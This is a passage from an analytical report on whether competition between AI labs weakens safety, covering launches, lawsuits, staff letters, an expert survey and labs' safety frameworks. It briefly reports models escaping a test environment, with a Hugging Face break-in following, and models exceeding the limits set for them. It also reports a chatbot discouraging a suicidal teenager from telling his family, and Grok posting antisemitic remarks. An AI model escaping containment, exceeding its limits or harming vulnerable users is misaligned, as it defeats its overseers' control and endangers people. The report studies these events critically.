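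OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, to test for sycophancy, and to try some models on volunteers first. Most of these changes affect what the company tests and how it weighs the results, and only the volunteer trials would clearly add time.

### Grok 4 and its missing system card

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on July 9, 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a demonstration built around top benchmark scores, from a company in "an accelerating race" with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI hadn't published a system card.

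That same week, Grok had made antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". *OpenAI and Anthropic have called xAI's standards "dangerous"* (Sultanli, 2025) reports that xAI took Grok offline after the remarks and only then launched Grok 4, though many accounts conflate the two events. The rush to launch Grok 4 may have taken attention away from the existing product, but a system card for the new model couldn't have prevented posts that came before it.

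xAI blamed the posts on the written instructions that it gives Grok before each conversation. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people, as Willison recorded. Willison also passed on a doubt from another programmer, Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change in instructions wouldn't push other companies' models into racism. Even if the instructions set off the behaviour, Bicking thought, xAI must have been much less careful when it trained the model.

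If the instructions alone were to blame, someone could have found the problem within an hour by asking Grok a few dozen political questions before making the change. If the training was at fault, xAI would have needed to do more of it, which might take weeks.

Users found that Grok 4 drew on Musk's personal political views in its answers. Testers could have found this fault quickly too, if they had looked for it and their managers had considered it one.

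Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch without safety documents "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI made similar criticisms, Futurism reported. Both work for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card. The missing card doesn't show whether xAI had skipped the safety tests.

Nobody has produced evidence that a rival's launch determined Grok 4's date. Barak pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek usually publish such reports. They are sometimes late, but they face the same competition as xAI, so competition can't explain why xAI published nothing. Its management or culture must account for some of the difference.

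### OpenAI's "code red"

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 model overtook OpenAI's on Arena. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, Newsday reported. OpenAI had declared code reds before, and its research chief, Mark Chen, described them as a way to focus effort on one topic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

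OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the following week. Executives had overruled some employees who asked for a delay, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red hadn't directly affected its timing, although the extra staff and attention had helped (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*).

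Both reports could be accurate. If OpenAI had already planned a December release, competition with Google may only have given executives a reason not to postpone it. The employees wanted more time to make the model "better", which may have meant more capable, safer or both.

The code red also delayed several products. OpenAI paused work on its Sora video generator for eight weeks. It postponed advertising, health and shopping agents, and a feature called Pulse, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was testing advertisements by February 9, 2026. Competition over one product can therefore delay others, including some that carry their own risks.

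Altman's memo also called for "better use of user signals", so that OpenAI would top rankings such as Arena. These signals include which of two answers people choose and their clicks on feedback buttons. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on such choices from the start, and some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The company said it had since changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced it with expert reviews and extensive tests.

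In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and one of the goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Competition of this kind can affect safety even if the company doesn't shorten its tests, because it changes what the company trains the model to do.

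The reports on GPT-5.2 described no harm from it, but they appeared within days of its release, which is too soon to tell much, especially about harm that builds up over months of conversation. Nobody appears to have traced a later injury to the decision not to delay the release.

### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known private suit concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide and took his own life in April 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August. By November the company faced five wrongful-death suits, and it now faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The families accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety.

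The most direct claim of haste is in the Raines' complaint, which alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, to beat Google, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. An OpenAI representative confirmed to the *Washington Post* that the testing took one week. The claims that OpenAI originally planned months of tests and that it changed the date because of Google are still allegations.

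Even if the parents prove both, they need to connect the lost time to their son's death. He died on April 11, 2025, almost eleven months after the launch and two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew. By then the company had changed the model several times. The tests it is known to have hurried were for catastrophic risks, so the parents would have to show that a longer schedule would have included tests of long conversations with vulnerable people.

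OpenAI's earlier knowledge of the risks may help them more than the launch date does. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at the company, tested how its technology responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company that had known about a danger for over four years could be at fault no matter how long it tested any one model.

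OpenAI denies that it cut corners on GPT-4o. It also says nobody yet knows how much chatbots contribute to mental illness, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. After the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to improve them.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

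The states' central allegation is about what OpenAI told the public, so they could win without showing that it rushed the launch. The private suits are more likely to produce evidence of haste. If OpenAI has to hand over messages from the spring of 2024 in those suits, they could show when its leaders chose the launch date and what they said about Google.

### The launches nobody investigates

Reporters and lawyers rarely reconstruct a launch that went well. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the dates of most of their releases in 2026. Drawing general conclusions from the famous cases is therefore risky, even if every detail in them is correct.

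The invented figures below describe two possible industries. Each makes 100 launches, of which ten fail.

| | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A, rushed | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Industry A, unhurried | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Industry B, rushed | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Industry B, unhurried | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

In both industries, eight out of ten failed launches were rushed, even though rushing makes failure 16 times as likely in Industry B and has no effect in Industry A. To tell the two industries apart, an investigator also has to look at the launches that went without incident.

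Warnings from staff raise the same problem. After a failure, reporters look for an employee who predicted it and often find one. At a company with thousands of employees, somebody probably objects to most launches, and people forget the objections that turned out to be wrong. The message against Bard would be stronger evidence if we knew how many similar messages Google's staff had written about products that caused no trouble.

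Reporters chose only some of the five cases because of a failure. The *Washington Post* wrote about GPT-4o's tests before anyone had publicly linked the model to deaths, and the *Wall Street Journal* described the dispute over GPT-5.2 before its release. But both newspapers relied on employees unhappy enough to talk. Trout counts the "growing number of stories" about rushed tests as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. The number could also grow because companies release more models, or because more journalists cover them.

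Launches that companies delay for safety are even harder to study, since a company may never announce the date it had planned. One exception is OpenAI's Astra. In August 2026 the company said it was delaying the model because hackers might use it to overwhelm the people defending computer networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Its models had escaped from a test environment for a second time, and a break-in at Hugging Face had followed. OpenAI's staff hadn't noticed the escape until Hugging Face disclosed in July that it had been hacked.

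GPT-6 Astra, presumably the same model, came out in the first days of September, less than four weeks after the announcement. If the delay prevented an attack, investigators would have no victim to interview or fault to trace. To judge whether the delay was worth the time, they would need to know what OpenAI changed in those weeks, and whether the version it had been ready to release in August would have helped hackers do things that the September version would not.

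## What staff report and what experts judge

An employee may know which tests a company skipped or what it changed while delaying a model's release, which outsiders can only guess. But few employees speak publicly, and those who do usually know only one team well. Outside experts take a wider view but have much less information.

### Resignations and the "right to warn"

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and, with Ilya Sutskever, led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quote Leike as saying that disagreements with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had reached "a breaking point".

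The most specific complaint was about compute, which Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get for its research. Altman and Brockman replied that weekend that they didn't yet know when future models would be safe enough to release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Both sides could be right, since a company can be willing to delay a launch and still give most of its chips to products. Leike's complaint is good evidence of a dispute over resources, but he didn't blame the dispute on a rival.

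Sutskever left the same week, "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, but praise from departing staff deserves some caution because OpenAI had asked leavers to sign restrictive agreements. Altman had to withdraw a policy that threatened to take back share options from people who didn't cooperate, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) recalls. Because criticism could cost leavers money, the public record probably made staff look happier than they were.

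In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, and described the departures as people "individually giving up". *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024) reported that he had also said OpenAI and others had "bought into the 'move fast and break things' approach".

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, by the count in Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. All four of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

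- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The letter doesn't mention rivals or launch dates, though people often cite it as evidence that labs are racing. The signatories wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", but a company without rivals would have such incentives too.

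William Saunders, who signed the letter after three years on OpenAI's technical staff, came closer to the claim about competition. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), prepared for a US Senate hearing on September 17, he said that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that, for long periods, security flaws would have let hundreds of engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's best models, including GPT-4.

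Saunders could observe those flaws directly, and an investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check them. Saunders also told the senators that the incentives to develop AI rapidly apply to the whole industry. That is a reasonable inference, but he was describing other companies from outside.

### Seven weeks to build Codex

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had earlier founded a company, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. His July 2025 essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, is unusual because he had no quarrel with the company and described its speed mostly with admiration.

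In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February it had several prototypes, other firms' coding tools were spreading quickly, and French-Owen's colleagues were "feeling the pressure" to launch. They merged two teams and built the agent, Codex, within seven weeks of writing the first lines of code. The team had about 17 people. When it needed more help, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day. Five people stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch to get the software running.

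French-Owen praised OpenAI for moving quickly, acting on good ideas regardless of who had them, and changing direction when it learned something new. He also credited it with offering its best models to the public, and thought everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing. The company had more people working on safety than its critics suggested, though he saw more attention to practical risks, such as self-harm and biological weapons, than to AI seeking power. He thought it should publish more of its safety work.

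His account supports the first two links of the claim about competition fairly well. OpenAI's staff watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely, and the team hurried because "every week counted". His account doesn't support the third link, because French-Owen thought the product was good and reported no harm from the pace. He didn't describe how anyone tested Codex for safety, so we can't tell from his essay whether the sprint shortened that work.

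Labs may move fast partly because they hire people who are used to working that way. Many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta, and French-Owen thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early days, including in its "desire to move really quickly".

French-Owen also offered a more ordinary explanation for departures like those Kokotajlo counted. OpenAI had grown from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and nearly all its leaders were doing very different jobs from two or three years before. He guessed that this alone accounted for about 70% of leaders' exits. He had little contact with the disputes of 2024, and his figure is no firmer than Kokotajlo's, but people do leave fast-growing companies for many reasons.

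### Working hours

During the Codex sprint, French-Owen usually worked until 11 p.m. or midnight, returned to the office at 7 a.m. and worked most weekends. If he worked throughout those hours, he worked at least 80 hours on weekdays alone. That is more than the 72 hours of "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. It became common at Chinese technology companies, and China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021.

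The comparison understates the demands of 996 in one respect, because employers that impose it expect it all year, whereas the Codex team kept up its pace for seven weeks and then launched. French-Owen called those weeks the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. He wrote that some teams at OpenAI were "sprinting flat-out all the time", while others kept a much steadier pace.

This is an anecdote about a team that made up less than 1% of the company, so it can't show what hours are normal at OpenAI or any other lab. A useful survey would sample staff at several labs, including people with no launch approaching, and ask about an ordinary week. It would also need to ask why they worked late, since they may do so because a rival is close, because their manager expects it, or because they enjoy the work and own shares.

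Long hours can also let a team finish a product in half the time without dropping any task, since seven 80-hour weeks contain as much working time as fourteen 40-hour weeks. But tired engineers make more mistakes, and longer hours don't speed up some checks, such as finding a fault that appears only after a month of use.

### More than a thousand signatures

The largest statement by AI staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 appeal for tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. Andrew Trask compared an early count with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz reprints the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

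The difference may mean that Anthropic's staff are more worried, but its chief executive also signed, which would have made signing easier for them. The other 90% or more are not necessarily opponents, since many of them may never have considered the question. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and noticed that Musk's lab was conspicuously missing.

Signing carried less risk than in 2024 because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on a July 28 copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list were anonymous.

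Some signatories described competition more directly than anyone had in 2024. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure "rewards whichever company or country is willing to move fastest". His colleague Leo Gao thought that no company or country was willing to stop alone. These comments show that some people inside the labs believe they are in a race.

The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow the automation of AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network read the statement more broadly, to mean that competition was pushing companies to release products faster than they could control them. He also told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

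### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

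*The Information* had run an article about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. In a four-page letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about this to the publication and denied doing anything improper with METR. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

Each gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, but only verbally. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

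An outsider can't tell who is right without the company's rules, the messages to METR and the record of Wang's access. OpenAI may have been unable to publish its evidence without revealing more confidential material, and the three may not have known everything the investigators had found.

The dispute is weak evidence about competition. Neither side said that a rival had influenced the decision or that the three had tried to delay a launch. The "near-term interests" Balesni mentioned could mean keeping up with Anthropic, but could equally mean avoiding lawsuits or embarrassment.

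Rivalry could still have mattered by making the company more secretive. Balesni had done "cross-company work" on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, which seems to mean work with other labs. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. A company with close competitors has more reason to guard its methods, and so to punish someone it thinks has shared too much, even if the sharing helps safety. There is no public evidence that this happened.

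The dismissals may also limit what outsiders learn, because fewer employees will talk freely to auditors if they think they could be fired for it. Amodei and others want evaluators to work inside the labs, but they would still depend on staff who are willing to explain what the evaluators are looking at.

### What 272 experts judged

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned a much wider group in a Delphi study, which asks experts the same questions repeatedly and shows them each other's answers. They recruited 272 people in 37 countries through direct invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each participant needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk.

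The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. After each round, members saw the others' answers and anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

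Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity among the 24 risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

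The panel estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three causes. Members may have thought competition unusually easy to manage. One suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it, but was less sure about a solution between countries. But members had to imagine the precautions for themselves, so they may have had very different policies in mind.

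It is hard to say how far the panel agreed on severity. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, requiring at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median. They didn't apply this test to severity, because members gave a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating, but they report that opinions differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. The average of 16.6% has a confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%, but individual answers could lie much further apart.

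Only 68 panel members claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who study a danger may be more worried about it than others. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good records do. When the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, competition wasn't among the five most popular answers. Only nine members worked at frontier AI companies, so the panel had little inside knowledge of how labs set launch dates.

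The wording of the question further limits the study's value. It defined competitive dynamics as a race between "AI developers or state-like actors" that increases the risk of their releasing unsafe systems. The ratings therefore combine competition between firms with competition between states, and nobody can separate the two. The definition also includes the disputed claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so members were judging how bad the results would be if that were true.

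One member expected AI firms to release products they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies had done, and thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take everything. Another reported raising the scores after reading other members' comments. The comments may have contained a good argument, or the member may simply have moved towards the views of the group.

The panel's judgement is not fully independent of the formal models. The study's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include Han, who helped to develop the SAFE/UNSAFE game, and Trout, who argued that competition leads firms to neglect rare disasters. Saeri and colleagues also cite papers by Armstrong and colleagues and by Askell and colleagues to explain why a cautious developer would lose ground. Some experts who agree with those models are therefore probably repeating an argument they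 had already read or written.

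## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Several AI companies have stated in advance how a rival's behaviour could change their own precautions. Anthropic has gone into the most detail, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework for catastrophic risks that it published in 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. These clauses are better evidence of competitive pressure than a chief executive's remarks about a race, because they specify when a company would relax its precautions.

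### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

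Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund show growing over time in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

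Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the implied promise to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But some more demanding future safeguards, such as security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

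In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.0 lacked this sentence. Anthropic first added wording on this point in April and described that change as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

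| Version | Starting point | What a rival's behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Looser rules in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Looser rules if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, with no general promise to pause | Stricter rules if Anthropic leads, or if all its close rivals are careful |
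| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which the company expects to happen often. In those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, while the old rules would have kept the strong ones.

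### What Anthropic will do if it leads, and if it doesn't

The two firmest promises in the policy's appendix on competitors apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could double the rate of progress in the field. To explain doubling, Anthropic supposes that models normally gain threefold from extra compute and threefold from better methods each year, or ninefold in all. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

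The appendix covers three situations:

- **Anthropic leads.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the developers with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
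- **One competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not commit to a delay if rivals are level with it or ahead and one of them is careless. It offers only to consider pausing. Critics of the AI race worry most about this case.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in March and expects its nearest rival to need until December. Its first promise requires it to hold the model back until it can show that the risk is contained. If it learns in June that the rival will have a similar model by July, that promise lapses, even if Anthropic still can't show this. The second promise then applies only if every close competitor has strong safeguards. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting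 good evidence about each one's safeguards, its chance of getting evidence for all four would be only 41%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its nearest rival gets closer. Anthropic's first promise follows the same pattern, committing the company to full precautions while it has a clear lead and leaving them to its discretion once the lead is gone. A clear lead would be unusual, since leads in AI have often lasted only weeks, though a model that could do the work of a whole research staff might produce a longer one.

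Anthropic might go ahead when it thinks the industry's overall risk is high, and justify this partly by the danger that other firms' models already pose. If so, it must explain in a public Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

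### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem, in which each company acting sensibly by itself leaves everyone worse off. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

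Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. So it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, before any had forced it to choose between its safeguards and its position.

In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security, meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

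Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on rivals, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change was primarily meant to fix design flaws. Protecting models against state-backed attackers could have required a pause of several years, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed the line would therefore have had severe consequences for the company, which put pressure on its risk assessments.

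Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped alone in those circumstances would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

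Competition seems to have been one cause of Anthropic dropping the pause, but not the only one. A company with no rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and expensive security, but it could have responded to both by waiting. Karnofsky accepts that a long slowdown might be right if other developers could be relied on to do the same, but he doesn't find it plausible that they would.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The company would have faced public scrutiny if it had broken a promise to pause. Because pausing is expensive, keeping the promise would have shown governments that the company believed its own warnings. Publishing a Risk Report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release costs the company much less.

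Critics also say that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's policy more favourably after studying it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather the company state its limits honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only by its staff, although Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

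A lab that pauses alone may still reduce risk. In Gan's model, one lab that cut back by itself lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the world would lose valuable safety work if a careful lab fell behind, which Gan leaves out.

### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI adopted a clause about rivals in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements for a particular kind of risk if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, then judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

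The last condition limits a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. If a careless developer released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40 out of 100, a company at 90 could drop to 41 and still meet the condition. Several companies with the same clause could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst developer's. The condition about overall risk is stronger, but the company itself judges whether it is met. The duty to announce the change is the most useful part for outsiders, who could otherwise only guess whether OpenAI had used the clause.

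Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did too. A year later, Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry in almost the same way.

Meta's framework, published the same month, also depended on rivals, though less obviously. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so it could rate a model as less dangerous if another company had already released one that gave an attacker as much help.

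By early 2026, all four companies had made some of their precautions depend on what others do. This is good evidence that they expect competition to affect safety, but much weaker evidence of how often it has. The companies might also have similar clauses partly because they got the same advice. METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, recommended an exception for the case where careful developers slow down and careless ones don't.

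### The case for a careful firm at the front

Amodei's argument for staying in the race begins with the claim that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If several companies will build powerful AI anyway, he argues, a careful company can do more good by joining them than by staying out. It can publish safety techniques that others adopt, attract staff who care about responsible practices, and give the public a detailed account of the risks.

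In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company shows that a safety practice is affordable, and rivals copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He insists that the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks a leading company has more influence on its rivals, but that a firm further back has some too.

Safety frameworks are the best-documented example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and note that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic adds that some companies have also built filters like its own against biological weapons. These filters are more impressive than frameworks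 because they change what a model does, which a framework may not.

Other companies were influenced partly by Anthropic's example, but METR was also promoting the idea to developers, and governments were asking for such policies. Google DeepMind published its framework just before a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies promised governments that they would have such a framework. Copying can also lower standards. Williams and Freund fear that rivals who follow Anthropic because it is respected may also follow it in dropping a promise to pause.

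The main objection to the argument is that a strong, careful lab makes other labs hurry. Amodei concedes this, but says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. But Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

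By Gan's figures, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If all three labs then raised their safety research from 5% of their compute to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%. A careful entrant would therefore have to persuade the whole industry to do five times as much safety research to roughly offset the risk it added by entering.

The scenario is hypothetical, and it probably overstates how much danger Anthropic's existence adds. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and without Anthropic many of its staff would presumably have made other labs faster. But the comparison shows why a list of copied practices isn't enough to settle the question. Those practices have to reduce the danger by more than the extra competition increases it, and nobody has measured either effect.

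In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody yet knows how to control much stronger systems, a company can follow excellent procedures and still fail.

### Slowing down without a promise to

Competition does not always prevent AI firms from slowing down. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training. It later halted training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models got beyond the limits it had set for them.

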